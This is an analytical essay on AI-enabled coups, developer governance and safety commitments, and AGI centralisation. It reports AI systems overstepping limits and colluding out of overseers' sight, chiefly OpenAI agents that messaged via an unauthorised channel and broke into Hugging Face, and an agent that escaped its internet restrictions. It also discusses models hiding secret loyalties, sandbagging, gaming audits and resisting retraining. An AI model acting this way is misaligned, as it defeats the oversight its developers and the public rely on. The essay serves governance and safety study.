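A developer's leaders could use this help to hack the robots an army already has. If the same AI had designed most of them in a hurry, they might share flaws, and finding a few would let the attacker disable some robots and take over others. The leaders could also build a private force. Forethought imagines a company that has replaced its employees and owns a huge number of factories and general-purpose robots. When the government tries to break it up, the chief executive has the robots make thousands of tiny drones,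 which attack the country's leaders and patrol the capital. In the past, building a private army of this size would have required thousands of people to keep it secret.

Davidson is less sure that exclusive access would be enough by itself. He points out that a quick, secret build-up of weapons would be possible only if some of the more science-fictional claims about superintelligence were true. He also expects AI to become good at strategic planning later than at programming, because political plans take a long time to succeed or fail and so give AI little to learn from. The likelier danger is that exclusive access makes every other kind of misuse easier. For example, a chief executive with the best AI researchers could hide a loyalty that outside experts with weaker tools could not find.

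### Why solving alignment is not enough

*Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) argues that knowing how to align AI might make some of these dangers worse. The paper assumes an AGI that is better than humans at virtually all cognitive work and able to dominate humanity if it tried. A misaligned AGI may well try, because power and resources are useful for almost any goal, but an aligned one would give the same power to whoever directs it. Deliberate misuse even depends on alignment, since nobody can use a system that ignores instructions to set up a dictatorship.

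One objection to the claim about misaligned AGI is that extreme power may be no more useful than a moderate amount, and that an AGI may have better ways to reach its goal than attempting a difficult takeover. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reply that a takeover would be easy for a sufficiently superior system, and that more power is always useful for an open-ended goal, such as maximising pleasure. The system could also pursue power alongside its other methods, just as people who need water most of all still look after the rest of their health.

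Another objection is that an AGI may have no single goal, only a collection of habits that training has reinforced. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung answer that any system worth calling AGI will be able to plan, and that habits selected for being useful may include seeking power. These replies are reasonable but speculative, and the two claim only that the argument for a takeover is credible, not proven.

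They describe the problem as a trade-off. In principle a developer could align AGI without making misuse easier, but they think many current techniques probably do make it easier. Davidson adds that a leader who wants to stage a coup needs only to believe that the AI is loyal. If it is misaligned and hiding this, it might help the leader take power and then take power from the leader.

### Whether loyalty to the law is a way out

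Developers might avoid the dilemma by aligning AGI to the law or to broad ethical principles instead of to the person giving it orders. Such a system would neither seize power nor help its owner do so. Forethought recommends training AI systems to follow the law, but its own discussion shows that this approach leaves many questions unresolved.

Existing laws assume that soldiers and staff are human, so building a secret loyalty into an AI model may not be illegal. Davidson thinks a robot army that simply obeyed the president would violate the spirit of the US Constitution, but he isn't confident that the text forbids it. A head of state who controls the legislature can also change the law. Broad principles would cover more cases than specific rules, but they are vaguer, so somebody has to decide what they mean.

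Deciding what an AI's rules mean is a form of power. If the AI follows the intentions of whoever wrote the rules, the writers may have intentions that no other reader could detect. If it defers to a committee or a court, either body could use the AI to stage a coup. A human army would probably ignore a supreme court that baselessly claimed all the powers of government, but a perfectly deferential AI would obey. If the AI relies on its own reading of the rules, somebody may find a loophole. Forethought suggests having the AI predict what a committee would say in good faith. This sounds better but is hard to define. Forethought's firmest advice is to put enormous effort into testing unusual cases in advance.

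A developer that can train a model to respect the law can also retrain it not to, so the model's principles may not protect against misuse by the developer's leaders. But if the model's principles make it resist retraining, people may be unable to correct it when the developer has got those principles slightly wrong, which brings back the danger of misaligned AI.

Aligning AGI to the law therefore doesn't fully escape the dilemma. It takes power away from the people who give a system its daily orders, but leaves it with those who write and interpret its rules and retrain it. This is still a considerable improvement. An obedient model will carry out an executive's harmful order straight away, whereas a law-abiding model would have to be changed first, and colleagues and auditors can watch for such changes.

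### What could stop a determined chief executive

Security plans are often designed for insiders less powerful than a developer's leaders. *AI Integrity* (2026) describes insiders who might tamper with a model as limited to their own access and expertise, and lists ideology, foreign recruitment and personal grievance as their motives. This describes a rogue engineer well, but a chief executive can demand more access, may have an AI workforce to supply the expertise, and might simply want power.

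Forethought would begin with the model specification, a document describing the behaviour that the developer trains a model to follow. The specification should forbid the model from helping anyone stage a coup, get around the company's security or insert secret loyalties. An executive could avoid these rules by using a version of the model without them, which technical staff can often produce through further training during ordinary research. A plotter could also divide the work into innocent-looking pieces, because research on detecting secret loyalties looks much like research on creating them. Forethought proposes logging such work and requiring several people to approve it, especially when it uses a lot of computation, but this works only while those people are willing to say no to their boss.

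Audits for secret loyalties would examine a finished model for hidden aims. Forethought wants independent auditors to see the model's internals, its training data and the code that produced it. But the company decides whom to let in and what to show them. An executive who knew the auditors' tests could train the model to pass them, so Forethought proposes dividing development between separate teams. Davidson thinks the ideal conspiracy would include both the people who shape a model's personality and the people who check it. The company could also store a digital fingerprint of each model in several places, which would expose later tampering but not a loyalty that was already there when the company took the fingerprint.

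Sharing access would make it harder for one person to have the only powerful AI. Forethought proposes making strategic advice widely available, giving hacking tools first to those who defend critical systems, and having several government bodies oversee weapons research. Employees and auditors would get the same AI researchers as the executives. But outsiders may not know whether their access is worse. A chief executive could withhold a better model, or share the model but keep most of the computing power needed to get the best results. A model could also deliberately do poor work for everyone except the person or group it secretly serves.

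The military could buy robots from several suppliers, so that no single company could corrupt the whole force. This would achieve little if all the suppliers used the same developer's AI to design their robots, so Forethought also wants several AI projects behind them. Programming the uncorrupted robots to stand still in a constitutional crisis could let the corrupted ones win, as the disloyal 10% do in Davidson's example. An off-switch that human officers control, and that does not depend on the AI's judgement, seems more useful.

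Forethought admits that a powerful leader might remove many of these protections. It replies that removing some of them, such as the terms of a government contract, requires another party's consent, and that many people would take power only if given an easy opportunity. A chief executive who would never plot for years might still be tempted by a workforce that already obeyed every order. This reply is persuasive about opportunists, but against a determined executive, the protections depend on employees, officials or board members who can refuse, and who still understand the work well enough to know when they should.

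### Whether company leaders are the main danger

Forethought acknowledges that its scenarios are not yet possible because they need AI far beyond present systems, and the routes through loyal or hacked robots also need armies to have automated much of their fighting. But it argues that AI is improving fast and that good rules take time to write. This argument is strongest for secret loyalties, because an executive could insert one years before any army bought the resulting system. The Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*, a repeat of another interview with Davidson, estimates the likelihood of an AI-enabled coup at 10% over 30 years. That figure can be little more than an informed guess, because there is no precedent.

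Other critics think misaligned AI is the larger danger. Davidson tentatively agrees, ranking coups second in importance, but he thinks extra work on coups is more valuable because so few people do it. Pistillo and colleagues warn that a misaligned agent could pass its misalignment on to the models it helps to build, much as a secret loyalty planted by an executive would spread. Many remedies, including audits and tight security, would help against both dangers.

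Fear of misalignment might even discourage plotters. Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, suggested to Davidson that an executive who builds a secretly loyal AI has learned that AI can hide its loyalties, and should worry that it is also hiding a different loyalty from the executive. Even a 5% chance of this, Filan argued, would be a bad gamble for someone whose life is already comfortable. Davidson answered that the company would have better tests than anyone else, and that a model trained to fool outsiders would not necessarily be able to fool its makers. He also thinks companies will deploy AI widely despite some risk of misalignment. But he conceded that a plotter would have to push AI into the military unusually quickly, and that an executive who took misalignment seriously would hesitate to do that.

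The objection that heads of state are more likely culprits is harder to answer. A president can openly demand obedient military AI as commander-in-chief, so he or she doesn't need a secret loyalty that somebody might discover. Elected leaders have also dismantled democracies before, as in Venezuela. Companies have rarely staged coups, and the best-known case involved an American fruit company in a much poorer country. Davidson knows of no arms manufacturer that has tried. He says this is because weapons need soldiers to use them and armies buy from many firms, and AI could change both. A company also has the best systems by default, while a president would have to interfere with its work to get exclusive access.

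Presidents seem a greater danger than developers' chief executives, at least until AI can reliably hide whom it is loyal to. But a president who wants an obedient robot army will probably have to get its software from a developer, and a developer can refuse if its contracts and its models' training rule out helping with a coup. If a law tried to protect the public from chief executives by letting the government rewrite those rules on its own, it would remove one of the checks on the president.

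## What holds developers to their promises, and how they have behaved

The leading developers have made many promises about AGI, and a director or employee who wanted to resist a chief executive could appeal to some of them. Resisting is much easier if someone outside the company can enforce the promise, but few can be enforced this way. OpenAI has made the most ambitious promises and has revised several as it has grown.

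### OpenAI's promise to stand aside

OpenAI's founders worried early on about one person controlling AGI. In September 2017, while they were negotiating over a for-profit arm for OpenAI, then a charity, the co-founder Ilya Sutskever emailed Musk and Altman on behalf of himself and Brockman. Musk had feared that Hassabis would use DeepMind to create an "AGI dictatorship". Sutskever wrote that he and Brockman shared this fear, and that it was a good reason to reject terms under which Musk could become a dictator himself. He also asked Altman why he cared so much about being chief executive. Musk left the board the following February, and the emails came out years later in his lawsuit against the company. The founders did not want to rely on each other's good intentions, even though they knew each other far better than the public knows any of them.

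OpenAI's 2018 Charter promises that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI will stop competing with it and start assisting it. The company would settle the details case by case, but a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project succeeds within two years. The aim was to avoid a race that left no time for safety precautions.

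It is unclear whether this promise still stands. OpenAI published new principles in April 2026 that do not mention it, but the company did not withdraw the Charter, which was still on its website in June. When OpenAI restructured in 2025, it also agreed with California to keep publishing the Charter as the principles it would use to carry out its mission. Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*, therefore goes too far in taking the omission to mean that the company would no longer step aside.

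But the promise is weak. Not For Private Gain, a coalition critical of OpenAI, points out in its *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) that the promise isn't legally binding because it isn't in the company's certificate of incorporation. In *Our principles*, the April document, OpenAI also expects to change its operating principles over time and commits only to being open about when, how and why.

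OpenAI could also keep to the Charter's wording without ever standing aside. The latest forecast by Shane Legg of Google DeepMind is already close to the odds the Charter describes, but OpenAI would decide whether Google's project was value-aligned and whether it was ahead. And if Brockman is right that OpenAI has already built AGI, no other project can build it first.

OpenAI once presented this clause as one of two safeguards against its own incentives. The other, described in *Planning for AGI and beyond*, was a cap on investors' returns, meant to reduce the company's incentive to take catastrophic risks for profit. The restructuring removed the cap and ended the nonprofit's right to govern AGI once somebody had built it. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology had previously excluded AGI, which left OpenAI free not to commercialise it. Willison (2026), who tracked the wording of that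 exclusion over the years, found that it seemed to lapse in April 2026.

### The board that dismissed Sam Altman

On paper, OpenAI's original board had more power over its chief executive, Sam Altman, than almost any other board in the industry had over its own. It was the nonprofit's board, had no duty to investors, and could dismiss Altman whenever it thought the mission required it. It dismissed him on 17 November 2023, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with the directors.

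Altman's dismissal lasted five days. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to follow him to Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. The board took him back, and most of the directors who had voted to remove him left. Many employees were about to sell shares at a price that depended on the company staying intact. The directors also explained their decision very badly, and a law firm that later reviewed the affair found that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. So the employees may have been right to resist. Either way, the board could not use its legal power to dismiss him without destroying the company it was supposed to oversee.

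AGI could strengthen either the board or the chief executive. If AI systems did most of the engineering, a staff walkout would do less damage, so the board could dismiss the chief executive more easily. But the chief executive might also be able to ignore the staff, and would probably have more day-to-day control over the AI systems than part-time directors would.

### The conditions set by two attorneys general

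In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to end the nonprofit's control of its business. It needed the attorneys general of California and Delaware not to object, because they are legally responsible for supervising charities. Delaware's attorney general represents a charity's beneficiaries, and the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) identifies OpenAI's beneficiaries as "all of humanity". The two states obtained 20 concessions before the deal closed in October 2025.

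Under these terms, the nonprofit appoints and can remove the directors of the new public benefit corporation. In safety and security decisions, the directors may consider only the mission of ensuring that AGI benefits everyone, not shareholders' profits. The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release even if the model passes the company's own risk tests. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, can attend all of the company's board meetings but cannot serve as a director.

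The attorneys general can enforce these terms. The California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) sends disputes to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and OpenAI cannot end the agreement without the state's consent. OpenAI must also give 21 days' notice before agreeing to a change of control or mission. These powers are the strongest outside check on how any of the developers is governed, though members of the public who think OpenAI has broken the agreement can do little except complain to an attorney general.

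The directors' mixed loyalties are a more serious weakness. Most directors sit on both boards, so they must oversee their own decisions. In September 2026 the nonprofit appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, as the second director who serves only on its board, but *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical scorecard, notes that this still makes only two out of 11. Other shareholders can also remove up to a third of the board in any year by a two-thirds vote, so a director who often put the mission before profit might lose their seat.

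Not For Private Gain found two further problems. The rule about considering only the mission does not clearly cover decisions such as lobbying against a safety law. The nonprofit can halt a release, but it will receive extra shares if the company's value rises at least tenfold within 15 years, which gives it a financial reason to let releases go ahead.

When the deal closed, Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. A little evidence has since emerged. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), Kolter testified that his committee had twice formally asked to delay a model, that its requests for more data had delayed other models, and that it had met no resistance. He did not explain what was wrong with the models. The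 coalition also found no sign that the committee, whose members are all part-time, had its own staff to oversee the company.

Kolter was testifying in Musk's lawsuit, which tried to hold OpenAI to its founding purpose. Musk had put $38 million into OpenAI in its first years and claimed that Altman and Brockman had turned a charity into a business for their own benefit. On 18 May 2026, after three weeks of testimony, a jury in Oakland took two hours to decide he had sued too late (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). The jury was only advisory, but the judge accepted its verdict the same day (OPB, 2026, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*). She said so much evidence supported the verdict that she had been ready to dismiss the case "on the spot" (Fortune, 2026).

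The court therefore never ruled on whether OpenAI had betrayed its purpose. Musk said he would appeal, The Free Press Journal reported. He was poorly placed to represent the public, since he runs a competitor and, if Sutskever's email is accurate, once wanted control of OpenAI for himself. The case also shows that litigation is a bad way to hold developers to their promises. A claim for breach of charitable trust must be brought within three years, and an outsider may need most of that time to discover that a company has broken its word.

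### Anthropic's trust, and the companies without one

Anthropic was never a charity, so no attorney general has a comparable role there. Its main safeguard is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a small group of trustees who have no financial stake in the company but hold a special class of shares that lets them elect some of its directors. The number they elect was designed to grow to a majority of the board. The trustees pick their own successors, so investors cannot simply vote in a board that puts profit first. A board with a majority chosen by the trustees could replace the chief executive.

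A large enough supermajority of Anthropic's stockholders can change the company's trust, or take away its powers, without the trustees' consent. By Anthropic's description, the parties who can enforce the trust are the company and groups of stockholders who have held a sufficient stake for long enough. The trust is meant to restrain these same parties. There is no well-known case of the trustees overruling Dario Amodei, so nobody can say whether they would do better than OpenAI's board did in 2023.

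Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have nothing equivalent. DeepMind spent years asking Google for a more independent legal structure, but the talks ended in 2021 without one. xAI began as a benefit corporation under Nevada law but gave up that status in 2024. Shareholders in Alphabet or Meta can sue directors who neglect their duties, but those duties mainly protect the shareholders. Since one or two people control the votes at each parent company, the main restraints on them are the general law and their own judgement.

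### Promises to pause

All the leading American developers also have safety frameworks, which are written policies setting out which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if they find them. The most important promises in these frameworks were to stop. For example, in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training more capable models if it could not yet apply the safeguards those models needed.

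Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped this commitment. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). A reasonable argument for the change is that if a careful developer pauses and a careless one does not, the careless one may build AGI first, leaving everyone less safe. But a promise to pause only with a significant lead means little while leads are as short as they are now. The change also suggests that any framework is likely to weaken under competition, because Anthropic removed the promise when keeping it might soon have put the company at a disadvantage.

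Under its Preparedness Framework, last revised in April 2025, OpenAI is also supposed to halt further development once a model reaches a "critical" level of capability in cyberattack, biological and chemical research or AI research. Astra came close to that level in August 2026, and OpenAI paused some of its training and testing. The company restarted its largest training run on 28 August, designated Astra critical for cyberattack on 1 September, and began releasing it two days later.

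OpenAI's framework had no safeguards ready for this, because the company had intended to write those for critical models before any model reached that level. Not For Private Gain therefore objects that OpenAI was improvising its protections when it needed them. The objection seems right, even if the protections were good. When a company badly wants to release a model, a rule fixed in advance is much more likely to restrain it than one written that same month by people who know what the delay is costing.

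In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with Californian and European rules. Breaking it can lead to penalties under SB 53, California's law on frontier developers. But it leaves out OpenAI's strongest promises, so the company can break those without a penalty. It does not include the promise to stop development at the critical level, and it says that OpenAI "may" seek outside input, whereas the Preparedness Framework commits the company to working with third parties on its tests. The new framework also applies largely to released models, although a developer's most dangerous systems may be ones it uses only internally. After the Hugging Face attack, the company did ask California to strengthen SB 53, which it had originally opposed, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026).

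### The pledge to let outsiders in

On 12 September 2026 Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay arguing for slower development of the most advanced models. He proposed that developers admit outside evaluators and coordinate on the pace of progress, and that governments cooperate across borders. Anthropic could act on the first proposal alone, and he promised that it would give "embedded" evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Altman quickly promised the same for OpenAI.

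Outside evaluators had already tested developers' models. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR examined the participating developers' most capable internal models, including their unedited reasoning. But METR needed the developers' approval to publish confidential facts, and many other evaluators saw only a finished model shortly before its release.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why that is too late. A misaligned model could do serious damage inside a company long before its release. Much of the danger also comes from how a company works, such as whether its monitors cover all of its agents, which testing the model does not reveal. Models may also recognise a test and behave better during it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did so while OpenAI was still testing them, so an evaluator who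 waited for the finished product would have missed the attack.

Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, in Tom's Guide, reports that Anthropic pays for this work directly and that the two companies already ran a joint business group. A group of evaluators published an open letter arguing that no one should assess a developer with which they have other significant business. They have a point, because a firm that earns money selling Claude to its clients has a reason to avoid embarrassing Anthropic. METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic are better evidence that the company will let critics in, although it made cuts to METR's published report.

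OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks. Transluce, a non-profit, will examine OpenAI's own alignment tests for gaps. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will help to monitor training. Its role is closer to a contractor's than an auditor's, because its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, as ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* notes.

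Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month project in which a team of six works inside OpenAI to find out whether models could secretly work against the company and whether it would notice. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask for confidential material to be removed but may not suppress a finding merely because it is unfavourable, and Apollo may tell readers how any cuts affect its conclusions. These rights are valuable, but it is worrying that Apollo cannot publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal, but readers may not learn what the employee said.

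The writer Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the agreements but argued that they fall short of what Altman had promised. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), he notes that OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the voluntary accord that developers signed at the White House in late September, and did not mention Altman's pledge. OpenAI says assessors get "some of the same internal resources" as its researchers, depending on what each evaluation needs. An assessor whose access depends on an agreed question is less likely than an employee to stumble on a problem that nobody asked about.

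The pledges also depend on employees being willing to talk. Before the agreements were final, OpenAI fired three people for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were really fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI disputes this account, and outsiders cannot tell who is right. Even if the company had good grounds, the dismissals will probably make other employees more cautious with the new assessors.

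By December 2026, both companies had done part of what they promised, and Apollo's four months will not end before March 2027. Neither pledge gives an evaluator the power to stop anything. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that such arrangements may not achieve much if the findings have little influence on development decisions.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

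OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026. About 1,200 agents were supposed to be working in isolation, but they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through a channel that OpenAI had not authorised, and about 700 joined the attack. Over a weekend they took more than 17,000 actions. They ran their own code on Hugging Face's servers and took passwords and private software. They also gained administrator access to some of OpenAI's own systems. METR reviewed the agents' records and concluded in August that the agents seemed mostly to be trying to work out how the evaluation was scored.

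The worst part of the record for OpenAI is how many warnings it had before the attack. Not For Private Gain assembled the timeline from later disclosures by the company and its researchers. The agents had been using an improvised message board since 12 May, and a team at OpenAI noticed messages but did not understand their significance. On 27 June staff connected suspicious activity to the evaluation and advised that stopping it "was not required". On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI repaired it, accidentally wiping the message board, and resumed testing three days later. The attack followed on 11–13 July. OpenAI did not realise that its own agents were responsible until about a week later, after Hugging Face had announced the intrusion and gone to the police.

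OpenAI had software for spotting dangerous intentions in its models' reasoning, but was not running it on these evaluations. This seems less excusable than failing to foresee a new kind of attack, because the company had stressed the need to monitor models used internally. It is not publicly known whether anyone told the Safety and Security Committee about the earlier incidents. If nobody did, the committee's power to halt a release was of little use, since the harm came from a test.

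Other developers have had similar failures. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had accessed the systems of three outside organisations during badly configured tests. Not For Private Gain reports that a Meta model also gained unauthorised access to another organisation's systems, but considers OpenAI's case the most serious. OpenAI's later reviews found more incidents. In September the company disclosed that its agents had interacted in unexpected ways with websites of the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. ITPro lists the hacking of an Australian government website among the incidents that came to light after the attack.

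California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had announced a formal investigation in September and soon served a subpoena. In *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), the state's Department of Justice argued that developers have a legal duty to prevent cyberattacks by their models during testing as well as after release. Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. He called the attack "the predictable result" of a culture that put growth ahead of safety, and described it as one of 80 known incidents. His office complained that OpenAI had not answered detailed questions about the extent of the problem, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

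OpenAI replied that it had made an extensive and open effort to understand the incidents, and that the lawsuit singled it out for a difficulty every major developer had found, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. No court has yet tested Bonta's allegations. They rest on public nuisance and unfair competition laws, which apply to any business, so a state could bring much the same case against Anthropic, Google or Meta, none of which has signed an agreement like OpenAI's. But these laws mostly apply after harm has been done, and a lawsuit may take years.

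### What the developers gave up voluntarily

In 2026 the developers also took steps that lost them money or time. Anthropic held back Mythos, and in November it delayed training its next model without claiming to be far ahead, which went beyond the kind of pause that version 3.0 of its policy describes.

OpenAI announced on 18 August that it would slow its training while it adopted new safeguards. On 20 September, an agent in a training run got past the restrictions on its internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI then paused all other tool-based training, testing and use of its most capable models, and said it would resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards, according to the Associated Press and the Press Trust of India. Later that month the company shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised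 limits in internal tests, Reuters reported, citing the *Wall Street Journal*.

The decision about GPT-6.1 Astra is probably the best evidence in OpenAI's favour. No regulator ordered it, and OpenAI could have kept the test results that revealed the problem private. The company also hoped to sell shares to the public, which gave it a strong reason to keep releasing better models. A sceptic could reply that, after the Hugging Face incident, another escaped agent could have done the company more financial harm than a cancelled release. This is plausible, but the public still benefits if fear of scandal makes a company act safely.

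OpenAI deserves some credit for its disclosures too. It published an account of the Hugging Face attack that included its own mistakes, and those admissions are now useful to the people suing it. But Hugging Face had made the intrusion public first, so OpenAI could hardly have kept quiet for long. The later disclosure about government websites is better evidence of candour, because it came out of OpenAI's own review.

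### Two ways to read this record

On the optimistic reading, self-restraint works. Rival companies under heavy commercial pressure stopped training runs, withheld models and let critics in, mostly without a law requiring it. They could act within days, while a legislature would have needed months just to hold hearings. OpenAI's safety committee asked for delays and got them. On this reading, the companies failed mostly because they didn't understand a new technology, and they responded by tightening their controls.

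The pessimistic reading is that developers' restraint depends on the goodwill of a few people. The same executives who ordered the pauses decided when to end them. Most of OpenAI's restraint came after an incident had already embarrassed it. Developers also gave up the promises that would have limited their freedom for years, such as OpenAI's profit cap and Anthropic's original commitment to pause. Altman wrote in April 2026 that AGI has a "ring of power" that makes people do crazy things, and that the answer is for nobody to have the ring. People who agree with him should not be satisfied with his good behaviour so far.

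The first reading is about what developers have done and the second is about what would make them keep doing it, so they conflict less than they seem to. The pessimistic reading matters more for AGI. A developer that paused for a few weeks in 2026 lost some revenue and perhaps its position at the frontier. During an intelligence explosion, it would lose far more by pausing, and going ahead might give it lasting power over everyone else. No developer has yet faced that choice, so their conduct in 2026 is weak evidence of how they would make it. The executives who made these promises may also have left by then, and their successors will not have made them personally.

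Amodei appears to accept much of this. The first step in his essay was the only one Anthropic could take by itself, and the others depend on its competitors and on governments.

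## One AGI project, a few, or many

Anthropic's safety policy no longer commits it to pause when competitors are close behind. A developer with no competitors could stop whenever it needed to, which is one reason some people want a single AGI project. But if that project misused its power, nobody else would have AI good enough to resist it.

Centralisation means that only one project in a country or alliance trains frontier models. A government could centralise by merging the existing developers or by closing all but one. It could instead let a few developers compete, as the United States does now, but supervise them much more closely. Or developers could publish the weights (trained parameters) of their best models, so that thousands of organisations could run and modify them. The choice affects how hard developers race, how easily someone can steal a model, how far its owners can abuse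 it, and how well they make decisions.

### Why more competitors can mean less safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of a race to build the first AI. Each team has a capability, c, which is a random number between 0 and a maximum, μ. Each team also chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins. Precautions therefore slow a team down, and a weaker team can beat a stronger one by taking fewer.

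The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. With an enmity of 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and with an enmity of 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. A higher μ means that skill matters more relative to cutting corners.

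Suppose there are five teams, enmity is 1, μ is 2, and no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. In equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing its own choice, every team sets its safety at 0.4. If one team cut its safety to 0.39, its chance of winning would rise by 0.005 (the cut divided by μ). Winning is worth 0.4 more to it than losing, so this would raise its expected payoff by 0.002. But the cut would also add 0.01 to the risk of disaster if it won. Since it already had a one-in-five chance of winning, this would lower its expected payoff by 0.002, cancelling the gain.

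A safety level of 0.4 means a 60% chance of disaster. If there were only two teams, each would already have a one-in-two chance of winning, so cutting corners would cost it more, and both would take complete precautions. The formulas in *Racing to the Precipice* give these risks of disaster for the same enmity and μ:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
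| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

Information about teams' capabilities makes the race more dangerous because a team that knows it is weak will take greater risks. When every team knows every other team's capability, the strongest team wins, but it can be only as safe as its lead allows. With an enmity of 1, a lead of 0.3 over the next team means a safety level of 0.3.

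Adding teams usually increases the risk. But if teams know only their own capability and μ is 10, going from two teams to five reduces the risk from about 1.3% to 0.5%, because the winner is less likely to be a weak team that gambled. Reducing enmity always lowers the risk. In the example with five ignorant teams, halving enmity cuts the risk from 60% to 20%. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams could build trust, share discoveries or merge.

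### What the race model leaves out

A single team in this model would take complete precautions because it would have no rivals. This makes centralisation look perfectly safe, but only because the model includes no danger other than accidents. If the winner used a well-behaved AI to rule everyone else, that would count as a success in the model.

The model also assumes that safety always slows a team down, but an AI that ignores instructions is a poor product. Commenters in *ai arms race* made a similar point, and one suggested adding a government regulator. If a regulator could hold all five teams to a safety level of 0.9, the risk would fall from 60% to 10% without any merger.

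The result about information concerns only what teams know about each other's capability, so it doesn't show that secrecy is good in general. A developer that could check its rivals' precautions might be more willing to keep its own. Armstrong and colleagues also concede that secrecy makes trust harder to build.

### Whether one Western project would race less

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, considers a merger of the Western developers, nearly all of which are American. They agree a merger would reduce racing within the West, though teams inside the project might still compete. But they think regulation could achieve much of the same reduction. Competition can also improve safety, since developers have reasons to look for faults in each other's models and to publish safety research that makes them look responsible.

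The race with China would continue after a merger, but pooling American chips might give the United States a longer lead and so more time to pause. China might respond by merging its own developers, or try to slow the American project by blockading Taiwan. Hadshar and Davidson also point out that a government which had created the project to beat China would find it politically hard to pause at the crucial time, even with a longer lead. This seems right, and it weakens the main argument for centralisation, because a longer lead only improves safety if the government is willing to use it to pause.

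### Security against theft

A thief who wants a frontier model can attack whichever developer has the worst security. Merging the developers into one project would leave fewer systems to defend, and the government would probably protect that project as it protects military secrets. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) cites a RAND report which found that, without government help, developers may be unable to stop a determined state from stealing their models.

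However, the government could give that help to several companies, or make them all meet the same high standard. A single project would also be a more valuable target, so it might face more serious attacks, and sooner. If it grew large enough, it could have more buildings and staff to protect than the separate companies had. Hadshar and Davidson therefore expect centralisation to do more to keep models from criminals and small states than from China, which has the resources to keep trying.

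Their view that several projects could be secure enough is probably too optimistic. More projects mean more people who can leak a secret, and a single successful theft may be enough. A country with several developers therefore needs even the least secure of them to be very secure, though it doesn't have to merge them.

### Abuse of power

The strongest argument against centralisation is that it would remove the people best able to notice and resist abuse. Engineers at a rival company have the skill to find a hidden loyalty in a model and a commercial reason to expose it. Competition also forces developers to sell their best systems. A single project could keep its best systems for itself, and it would probably work more closely with the president than any one of several competing companies would.

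Careful design could reduce these dangers. Many companies could adapt the project's models and compete to sell them, and the law could bar the project from lobbying politicians or investing in the media. Hadshar and Davidson doubt that such rules would last. A company in a competitive market shares its technology because it would lose money otherwise. A single project would share its technology only because a policy required it, and its leaders might ignore that policy once they were powerful enough.

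One reply is that people could wait a few years for the benefits of AGI if that made the world safer. But a small group with AGI could have its greatest advantage over everyone without it during those years, and it might use that time to make its position permanent.

Another objection to a single AGI project is that the power it gave its leaders might corrupt them. Sam Altman has compared AGI with Tolkien's ring, which corrupts even people who take it intending to do good, and something similar could plausibly happen in reality. Most people behave fairly well partly because they need the cooperation of others who are about as powerful as they are. The project's leaders might no longer need anyone's cooperation, and their positions would attract people who wanted that kind of power.

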